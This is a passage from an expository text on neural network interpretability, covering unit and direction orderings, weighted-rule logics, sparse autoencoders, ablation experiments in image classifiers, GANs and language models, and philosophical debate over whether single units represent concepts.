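However, a small circuit can still be hard to interpret. Each of the 200 units might also respond to unrelated things in other texts, and the experiment covered only four kinds of simple sentence. More direct evidence comes from questions that require the model to identify a city's state and then that state's capital. Small sets of units, rather than single units, encode steps such as the one from city to state, and changing their activations changes the answer.

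Training can also make units more selective. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then has few connections, so a concept is less likely to be spread over many units. The circuits that performed 20 simple test tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

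One task is to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task uses two signals from an early layer. The first is positive after any opening quotation mark, and the second is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one. Ranking text by the second signal puts double marks at the top and single marks at the bottom, so both ends of the ordering have a clear meaning.

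A good label can still miss part of a concept, as another circuit shows. The model tracks how deeply lists are nested to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It does this by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so the signal weakens as a list gets longer. The resulting ordering therefore depends on both depth and length. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from this that the model would close long nested lists wrongly.

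These models show that readable units are possible, but not that ordinary networks have them. Some units in the circuits respond to one thing across all the training data, and others don't. The models are also extremely inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues doubt they will ever match the most capable models. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the work on three language tasks and presents four lines of evidence that the method for extracting circuits can misrepresent how the model works.

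### Directions have orderings too

A direction gives every stimulus a score, so it orders the stimuli just as a unit does. Once we rescale the scores to between 0 and 1, model checking works for directions without change.

A layer has far more directions than units. In the example with four stimuli, units H1 and H2 provide two orderings, while directions that combine them provide 12 of the 24 possible orderings, including a, b, d, c for H1 − H2. In larger layers, directions can produce almost any ordering. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units and the domain has 1,000 stimuli whose lists of activations are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. We can then choose any score for each stimulus and solve 1,000 equations for the 1,000 values of v. Some direction therefore ranks the stimuli alphabetically by file name. An impressive ordering is weak evidence if someone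 searched for the direction that produces it, unless the ordering also holds for new stimuli.

Stimuli can also be ordered by the activation of a sparse-autoencoder feature. This activation is a weighted sum of the layer's activations plus a bias, passed through an activation function, often ReLU. Most stimuli tie at 0 because each feature is active for only a few of them.

What does single out units is the theorem that reads the network as weighted rules. It relies on each unit applying an activation function to its own weighted sum, which directions generally don't do. Take two inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden units:

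- H1 = max(0, x₁ − 0.5)
- H2 = max(0, x₂ − 0.5)

Suppose we treat the direction H1 + H2 as a concept with weighted rules for x₁ and x₂. φ-coherence requires stimuli with the same weighted total to have the same degree. With equal weights, the inputs (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) have the same total, but H1 + H2 is 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second. Other weights don't help, because starting from (0.5, 0.5), we can always change the inputs so that the weighted total stays the same while at least one input rises above 0.5.

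Without activation functions, units would have no special status. We could replace a layer's units with the same number of independent directions, adjust the weights on both sides, and have an equally valid description of the same network. Arora and colleagues suggest this is why their circuits are much smaller when they measure units directly after the activation function.

### Building rules on directions

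To describe a network with rules about features, we would need rules into each feature and rules out of it. The rules into a sparse-autoencoder feature are easy to write because the feature is a unit in an extra network. If feature k has weight eₖⱼ on unit j, we add T(Fₖ) ⊑ Cⱼ with weight eₖⱼ. The theorem covers these rules once the feature's activations lie between 0 and 1.

The rules out of a feature use the autoencoder's second half, which reconstructs each unit's activation from the features. Let fₖ be the activation of feature k and dₖⱼ its contribution to unit j. A unit in the next layer with weights wⱼ then has the weighted sum:

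Σⱼ wⱼyⱼ + b ≈ Σₖ (Σⱼ wⱼdₖⱼ) fₖ + b

The expression in brackets is the weight of the rule T(C) ⊑ Fₖ.

In the code with four units and six kinds, the reconstruction is exact when an image shows one kind. The unit that detects cats has weights of 1 on units 1 and 2, so its rules about features have a weight of 2 for cats, 1 for cars, trees, boats and horses, and 0 for lamps, with a bias of −1. A car alone gives a total of 0. If activations add when two kinds appear together, a car and a horse give a total of 1, the same as a cat, so the unit falsely detects a cat. The rules about features make this error visible, whereas the original rules refer only to units 1 and 2.

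In real networks the reconstruction is approximate, so one would have to add a concept for the error or accept rules that describe a slightly different network. Linking features in one layer to features in the next is even harder. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* points out that such features typically combine extremely many units, each with its own activation function. It proposes *transcoders*, which replace a layer of units with a wider layer that is trained to produce nearly the same output with few units active at once.

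Each unit of a transcoder applies its activation function separately, so the theorem would apply to the replacement layer after rescaling. But any conclusion would be about the replacement rather than the original layer, and a small error in the replacement can matter. In the example with four stimuli, the output unit's value for c is less than 0.01 above its value for b, so a tiny error could change the typical instance. The rules would also still not cover attention.

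### Logics that describe whole states

Balkenius and Gärdenfors (1991), in *Nonmonotonic inferences in neural networks*, attach propositions to patterns of activity rather than to individual units. A state of the network contains a pattern if every unit is at least as active as the pattern requires. To test whether proposition B normally follows from proposition A, they hold A's units at or above the required level, let the network settle, and check whether the settled state contains B's pattern.

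In one example, A is the pattern (1, 1, 0, 0) and C is (0, 1, 1, 0). Unit 2 excites unit 3, so the network settles into a state that contains C. If B also switches on unit 4, which inhibits unit 3 more strongly, C no longer follows. Exceptions therefore come from inhibition, without any ordering of stimuli.

"And" also differs from its counterpart in Gödel logic, which takes the lower of two truth degrees. Here, the pattern for "A and B" takes the higher of the two activity levels for each unit, because more activity means more information.

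Balkenius and Gärdenfors found that the "and" rule always holds but the "or" rule can fail. Cautious monotonicity seems to hold in most networks, but they give a counterexample that uses ordinary weighted sums. In it, two units inhibit each other, and whichever switches on first keeps the other off.

Leitgeb, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Inhibition Nets II*, proves exact results for simpler networks, whose nodes are either on or off and can block connections between other nodes. Each proposition corresponds to a set of nodes. Birds correspond to node 1, which switches on node 2, for flying, and node 3, for wings. Penguins correspond to nodes 1 and 4, and node 4 blocks the connection from node 1 to node 2. So normal birds fly and have wings, while normal penguins have wings but do not fly. For one class of these networks, the true statements of the form "normal As are Bs" always obey the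 six basic rules of Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, and any set of such statements closed under those rules describes some network in the class.

Both approaches can handle polysemantic units, since one unit can belong to many patterns. Superposition is a problem for both, because when patterns overlap, interference between features can lead to false conclusions. In the code with six kinds, "cat and lamp" corresponds to all four units being on, and that state also contains the patterns for car, tree, boat and horse. Leitgeb even reserves the state with every node on for a contradiction.

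d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, offer a general framework that includes many earlier methods. It builds on *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-Symbolic Computing* (2022), which maps every state of a network to logical information. The framework has three components: a map from each state to the situations it could describe, the set of states the network ends up in, and a way to combine the results. For example, suppose a network has two units, A and B, and always ends up alternating between both off and both on. If we collect the situations that these two states describe, the network encodes the statement "A if and only if B".

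| Approach | What has a meaning | When a statement is true | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giordano and Theseider Dupré | each unit | the top stimuli for one concept belong to another | each has a concept |
| Balkenius and Gärdenfors | patterns of activity | the settled state contains the conclusion | can belong to patterns |
| Leitgeb | sets of nodes | the settled state contains the conclusion | can belong to sets, or have no meaning |
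| d'Avila Garcez and Odense | whole states | it holds in every situation the network encodes | ignored by the map |

d'Avila Garcez and Odense leave hidden units out because designers add them for computing power, without an intended meaning. They also explain why the map needs restrictions. If a network always settles into the same state, we can map that state to whatever makes a chosen set of statements true, and the network then "encodes" those statements. They compare this to the philosopher John Searle's remark that, if we may assign meanings freely, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar.

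Assigning concepts to single units leaves the analyst much less freedom in choosing a map, because the activations determine each concept and its ordering. The analyst regains that freedom when concepts can be assigned to any direction or pattern. d'Avila Garcez and Odense suggest preferring maps that bear on how well the network can learn its data, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out general conditions for this.

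## Whether a unit's concept explains what the network does

Suppose a network classifies a photograph as a bedroom, and a hidden unit labelled "bed" has a high activation on it. It is natural to conclude that the network answered "bedroom" because it detected a bed. That explanation needs four premises:

- *Tracking*: the unit's activation is high for images with beds and low for other images.
- *Effect*: changing the unit's activation changes the output.
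- *Reason*: the unit affects the output because it tracks beds, not because of something else it responds to.
- *Relevance*: the effect makes a difference on this photograph.

Some of these can be true without the others. A unit with no outgoing connections could detect beds perfectly and have no effect on the network's output. If a unit responds to both beds and white walls, most of its effect could come from its response to the walls. A unit that usually affects the output may not change it for a photograph that also shows a wardrobe and a bedside lamp.

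### What orderings, labels and rules support

| Premise | Orderings | Labels | Weighted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | supply the evidence | state what the evidence should show | help only if one follows them back to the inputs |
| Effect | no support | no support | support it if one calculates with all of them |
| Reason | no support | no support | help only if the inputs define the concept |
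| Relevance | give the unit's rank on this input | no support | support it if one calculates for this input |

Model checking can't establish that a unit affects the network's output, because it uses only the recorded activations. T(Bedroom) ⊑ C₅₇ can have degree 1 even if no path leads from unit 57 to the output, since the unit and the output may respond to the same photographs.

The weighted rules describe the connections, so we can use them to calculate the effect of fixing a unit's value. For unit 57, we delete the rules for C₅₇, give C₅₇ a fixed degree, and keep all the other rules. In a layered network, φ-coherence makes this the same calculation as running the network with unit 57 held at that value.

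The reason premise needs a further test. One could edit the bed out of the photograph and run the network on the edited version twice, once normally and once with the unit held at its activation for the original photograph. If the score for "bedroom" falls by 3 points in the first run but only 1 point in the second, much of the bed's effect on the score passes through the unit.

### A strong rule with no effect

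The weight of a single rule is a poor guide to a unit's effect. Suppose hidden unit H feeds K with weight 2 and L with weight −2, and K and L both feed the output O with weight 1. All three receiving units are sigmoids without biases. For any z, the sigmoid of −z is 1 minus the sigmoid of z, so:

K + L = φ(2H) + φ(−2H) = 1

O = φ(K + L) = φ(1) ≈ 0.731

| H | K | L | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.731 |
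| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| 0.9 | 0.858 | 0.142 | 0.731 |

The rules T(K) ⊑ H and T(L) ⊑ H have weights of 2 and −2, the largest magnitudes in the network, yet H never changes O. The four rules together imply that O is constant, but no single rule does.

This network also shows why removing a unit can mislead. If we fix K at 0, O falls to 0.611 when H is 0.1 and to 0.535 when H is 0.9, so K has an effect by the usual test. But in the intact network O is the same for every stimulus, so there is no difference in output for K to explain. Removing K also gives H an effect on O that it didn't have before.

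In a trained network, a unit's effects along different paths to the output are unlikely to cancel exactly. But they partially cancel whenever some paths have opposite signs, and a unit in a deep network usually has many paths to the output.

### Removing units from image classifiers

Researchers usually test for an effect by *ablation*, which means fixing a unit's activation at zero or at its average and measuring what changes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used it to find out whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured this with a selectivity index:

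selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

Here m is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and r is its average over the remaining classes. The index is 1 for a unit active for only one class and 0 for a unit equally active for all classes.

Morcos and colleagues set units to zero in three networks and compared each unit's selectivity with the resulting rise in the network's error. For handwritten digits, the correlation was only 0.095. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to raise the error less. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. They concluded that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network.

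A few months later, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, but also measured the change in accuracy for each class. One of their networks sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered the network's overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%.

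The two results are compatible, because a 15-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.04 points if the other classes are unaffected. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing selective units lowers overall accuracy less than removing other units, but found that it lowers accuracy more on the worst-affected class. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10%.

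Choosing the worst of 365 classes inflates such figures, since some class will always do badly by chance. In a control experiment, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions from the layer instead of units, and the damage to the worst-affected classes was smaller, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

#### Backup by other units

Removing one unit can also fail to reveal its role if another unit does the same job. Suppose units D1 and D2 each have an activation of 1 for dogs, and the output switches on when their sum exceeds 0.5. Removing either one lowers the sum from 2 to 1, which leaves the output on, while removing both switches it off. Testing the units one at a time would suggest that neither matters.

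*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes work by Rana Ali Amjad and colleagues, who found, as Morcos and colleagues had, that a unit's selectivity doesn't predict how much removing that unit alone harms the network. When they removed many units together, selectivity appeared mildly beneficial.

Removing units in groups also reduces accuracy on a single class far more than removing one unit does. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28% on average after five removals and by more than 40% after ten, while removing random units made almost no difference.

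Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, went further with another network for the same 365 kinds of place. They ranked the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by how much each one's removal hurt a class on the training images, then removed groups of units and tested on new images. For ski resorts, the task was to tell them apart from all other places, with chance at 50%:

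| Units removed | Ski resort accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Across all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average. Removing the other 492 units lowered it by only 3.6%.

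The four most important units for recognizing ski resorts are labelled snow, mountain, house and tree, as one would hope. But Bau and colleagues chose the units for their effect and looked at the labels afterwards, so the experiment is strong evidence that these units matter and weaker evidence about why. The snow unit might help because it detects snow, or because it detects large white areas.

#### Training for or against selectivity

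Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit it relied on, but not whether the network could have learned its task without such units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed this by adding the average selectivity index to the training objective to reward or penalise selectivity.

Penalising selectivity did little harm to accuracy. In a network for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. Even with selectivity down to 0.12, the network was about as accurate as one trained normally. On CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity twentyfold lowered accuracy by about 2%. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength tested, and a strong reward reduced it to about 25% on Tiny ImageNet.

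The penalty could have shifted selectivity from single units to directions (linear combinations of units). Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the directions with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty increased.

The results show that a classifier doesn't need class-selective units, but a particular network may still depend on the ones it has. Class selectivity also differs from having a readable concept. CIFAR-10 has six classes of animal and four of vehicle. A unit that responds equally to all six animals and never to vehicles detects animals perfectly, but its class selectivity index is 0.29. A moderate penalty on selectivity could leave many such units in place, but one that reduced selectivity twentyfold could not.

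### Removing and adding objects in generated images

The evidence is more direct when researchers choose units by label and then test whether the predicted thing changes. Bau and colleagues did this with a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), a network that turns random numbers into realistic images. A GAN's units are active before the image exists, so a unit for trees predicts where trees will appear instead of detecting them.

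They took a GAN that generates pictures of churches, found the 20 units in one layer that best matched trees, and set them to zero. Over 10,000 images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed the same, and the walls that the trees had hidden became visible.

Switching on 20 units for doors at a chosen position usually produced a door if the position was on a building. The door's size and style suited the building, and doors appeared most easily where there had been a window. Switching on the same units on a tree or in the sky almost never produced a door. The units' effect therefore depends on the rest of the image, and the description "these units produce doors" leaves out that condition.

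Some objects are harder to remove than others. *GAN Dissection* (2018) reports that removing 20 of 512 units from a GAN that generates conference rooms erased most of the people, curtains and windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller. Windows were also much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms.

This is better evidence for the reason premise than the ski resort experiment, because the label came first and the change was mostly limited to the labeled concept. It still leaves almost half of the tree area unexplained. In a GAN for kitchens, Bau and colleagues also found that their best window unit was inactive on some images with large windows, so other units can probably produce windows too.

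### Changing units in language models

In most recent experiments on language models, researchers select units associated with a topic or skill, change their activations, and compare the effect with that of changing random units.

*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports that setting a culture's units to zero hurt three models' predictions of text about that culture more than removing a language's units did. Units specific to a culture but not to a language accounted for about 76% of the effect. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) reports that removing units selected for grammar lowered accuracy on a grammar test by about 3%, but removing selected parts of the hidden states (the values passed from layer to layer) did no more harm than removing random parts.

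#### An effect without a known concept

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, found single units that control how readily a model recommends buying shares. They gave five models equal amounts of good and bad news about each of 427 companies and asked whether to buy or sell. The score was:

(buy decisions − sell decisions) / (buy decisions + sell decisions)

Adding a constant to one unit's activation throughout the text moved the score steadily in one direction as the constant increased, in all five models. In four of them, the score could move almost all the way from −1, where every decision is to sell, to +1, where every decision is to buy. Choosing the constant to make the score neutral changed about 30% of the decisions of Qwen3-8B, which has a built-in preference for buying.

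Park and colleagues selected this unit for how accurately it controls the decisions, not for which texts activate it. Their experiment shows that the unit affects the decisions in each of the five models, but it doesn't show whether the unit tracks optimism. In two of the models, a higher activation leads to more selling, which is another reason not to call it a unit for optimism.

#### A test that separates effect from reason

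Setting a unit to zero removes its whole contribution, including any part that is the same for every input. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows that this can be misleading. A small model answered ten two-option questions about capital cities, and Yavuz selected the 12 units whose removal most reduced the model's preference for the correct answer. Setting these units to zero reduced that preference by 27%, while removing 12 random units had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased questions and ten new ones.

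Yavuz then replaced the 12 units' activations with those from a different capital question. The preference barely changed, even when the answer to the other question was the other letter. The activations were nearly the same for all questions, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The units therefore behaved much like a bias, and there was no sign that they carried information about Paris or any other city.

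A second experiment used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The model has to get from the film to Simba, then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 units from the simpler question of who the main character is into the two-step question. The preferred answer changed from Scar to Simba, and similar changes occurred in 28 of 32 cases across three models. Copying random units never changed the preferred answer.

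This time the units do seem to carry something specific, because they had a much weaker effect on other two-step questions. But activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the preference for the right answer, so part of the effect comes from disruption rather than from inserting "Simba".

With 12 units there are only 4,096 possible subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. A few units were often enough to change the answer. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no unit in common could each change it. Such pairs were more common when the model's initial preference was weak, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for a weak preference after seeing some of the data.

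The company Goodfire had published a similar demonstration with a larger model, in which removing 18 units also changed "Scar" to "Simba". As Yavuz points out, this shows that removing these units is enough to change the answer, but not that all 18 are necessary or that removing other units wouldn't have the same effect.

#### The choice of replacement value

Different replacement values can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same units matter. Yavuz found that the 12 units for capitals mattered when set to zero but not when set to their average. In the image classifiers of Morcos and colleagues, setting units to their average did more damage than setting them to zero.

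This is probably because the more unusual value does more harm. Yavuz's units are almost always near their average, so zero is unusual for them. But a ReLU unit in an image classifier may output 0 on nine images out of ten and 5 on the tenth, in which case it never outputs its average of 0.5.

*Language Arithmetics* (2025) gives a more extreme example. Suppressing a language required setting the units to −1 in one model, where 0 was not enough, and to −2.5 in another. If the units rarely reach such values on their own, the experiment shows that they can be used to control the model, but gives less evidence about what they do in normal operation.

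Using activations from other real inputs avoids most of this problem, at least for a single unit. It also makes the question more precise by comparing what the network did with what it would have done if the unit had responded as it does to a particular other input.

### When does a unit represent a concept?

These experiments bear on a philosophical dispute about whether a unit represents beds just because its activation is high when a bed is present. The weakest view requires only this correlation, which implies that the unit also represents pillows, bedrooms and indoor lighting, since its activation correlates with them too.

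For a unit to represent a concept, Freiesleben requires that the unit be active for instances of the concept, and that removing or changing the unit remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. In Newton's theory of gravity, for example, the variable m represents mass because raising m raises the predicted pull on other bodies. The first condition corresponds roughly to tracking, and the second to a combination of effect and reason.

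Others think even this is not enough. According to Freiesleben, Florian Boge argues that networks have only "functional concept proxies", which function like concepts in some contexts but don't capture their meaning or their relations to other concepts. On this view, a bed unit could pass every ablation test without representing beds, because nothing in the network connects beds with sleep. Eamon Duede attributes much of the confusion to people mixing up two ideas of representation, one about what a part does and the other about what it relates to.

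#### The possibility of error

Many philosophers add that a representation must be able to be wrong. A map can show a bridge that isn't there, and a unit that represents beds should be able to signal a bed when there isn't one.

The concept C₅₇ doesn't allow for error, because any fox that activates unit 57 is a member of C₅₇. The fox counts as an error if the unit is labeled "dog" but not if it is labeled "dog or fox", so something other than the activations has to determine which label is right. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

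Bau and colleagues describe a good test case. They altered a photograph of a ski resort so slightly that people can't see the difference, but the network classified the altered version as a bedroom. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while units for beds, heads and sofas became active where there were none of these things. The bed unit's response was wrong if the unit represents beds, but right if it represents "beds or this kind of alteration".

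The history of training supports labeling the unit "bed" and counting its response to the alteration as an error. Real beds in the training images help explain why the unit acquired its connection to "bedroom", and the alteration played no part in that. How later layers use the unit is less helpful in choosing a label, because they treat its responses to real beds and to the alteration alike.

The same reasoning can count against an appealing label. Freiesleben mentions a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. If a unit in such a network responds to snow, and training strengthened it because it did, then the unit represents snow rather than wolves, and its response to a husky in the snow is not an error.

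#### Freiesleben's doubts and the replies to them

Freiesleben accepts that networks probably learn some human concepts, but doubts that single units represent them. The best matches in the original Network Dissection study have an IoU of only about 0.3, and one network has up to 37 units for airplanes. According to Freiesleben's reading of Zhou and colleagues, removing a unit lowers accuracy on the worst-affected class by only about 8% on average.

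One reply is that IoU is too strict a test of tracking. The airplane unit that Bau and colleagues found in 2020 has an IoU of only 0.09, yet a threshold on its activation separates airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy in a different collection of images. The unit's 14-by-14 grid is too coarse to trace an airplane's outline, and the program that marked the objects was also imprecise.

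Another reply is that removing a unit has little effect because other units compensate for it. Freiesleben expects that removing all 37 airplane units would do little damage, but removing 20 well-chosen units brought Bau and colleagues' classifier close to chance on one class. This result supports the case for small groups of units more than for single units, and those 20 units did not share a label.

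Freiesleben would be persuaded by a network whose units are active for human concepts and in which removing those units destroys the concepts' role. The tree units nearly meet this standard, and Freiesleben calls the earlier work on GANs a strong step in the right direction. But 20 units had to be removed to eliminate about half of the trees. On present evidence, Freiesleben's doubt seems justified for most single units but too strong for small groups.

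### Three uses for a unit's concept

How much of this matters depends on what the explanation is for.

*Explaining one decision* requires all four premises, and testing the last one requires an experiment on the same input. The changes in the bed and snow units may explain why the network classified the altered photograph as "bedroom". One could test this by restoring those units to their original activations and checking whether the output returns to "ski resort". Even if it does, naming these units gives only part of the explanation if other groups of units can also change the output.

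*Summarising behaviour over a domain* requires much less, and the logic is strongest for this purpose. The recorded activations determine whether a typicality inclusion between a hidden unit and an output is true, even if the unit has no effect. But people may misread "typical bedrooms activate unit 57" as "unit 57 makes the network answer bedroom".

To *predict behaviour on new inputs* from a unit's concept, we need the unit to keep tracking that concept outside the domain. The airplane unit did so on new photographs, but the bed unit failed on an altered one. Concepts can also help predict what an intervention will do. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict which class removing a unit would hurt most, based on how well the unit matches various visual concepts. They trained it on three copies of a network and tested it on two others, where it chose the right class out of 365 for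 39% of units.

For a small network, one can use entailment from the weighted rules to make predictions about all inputs without any label. In the example with cancelling weights, this would show that O is always 0.731, whatever H responds to.
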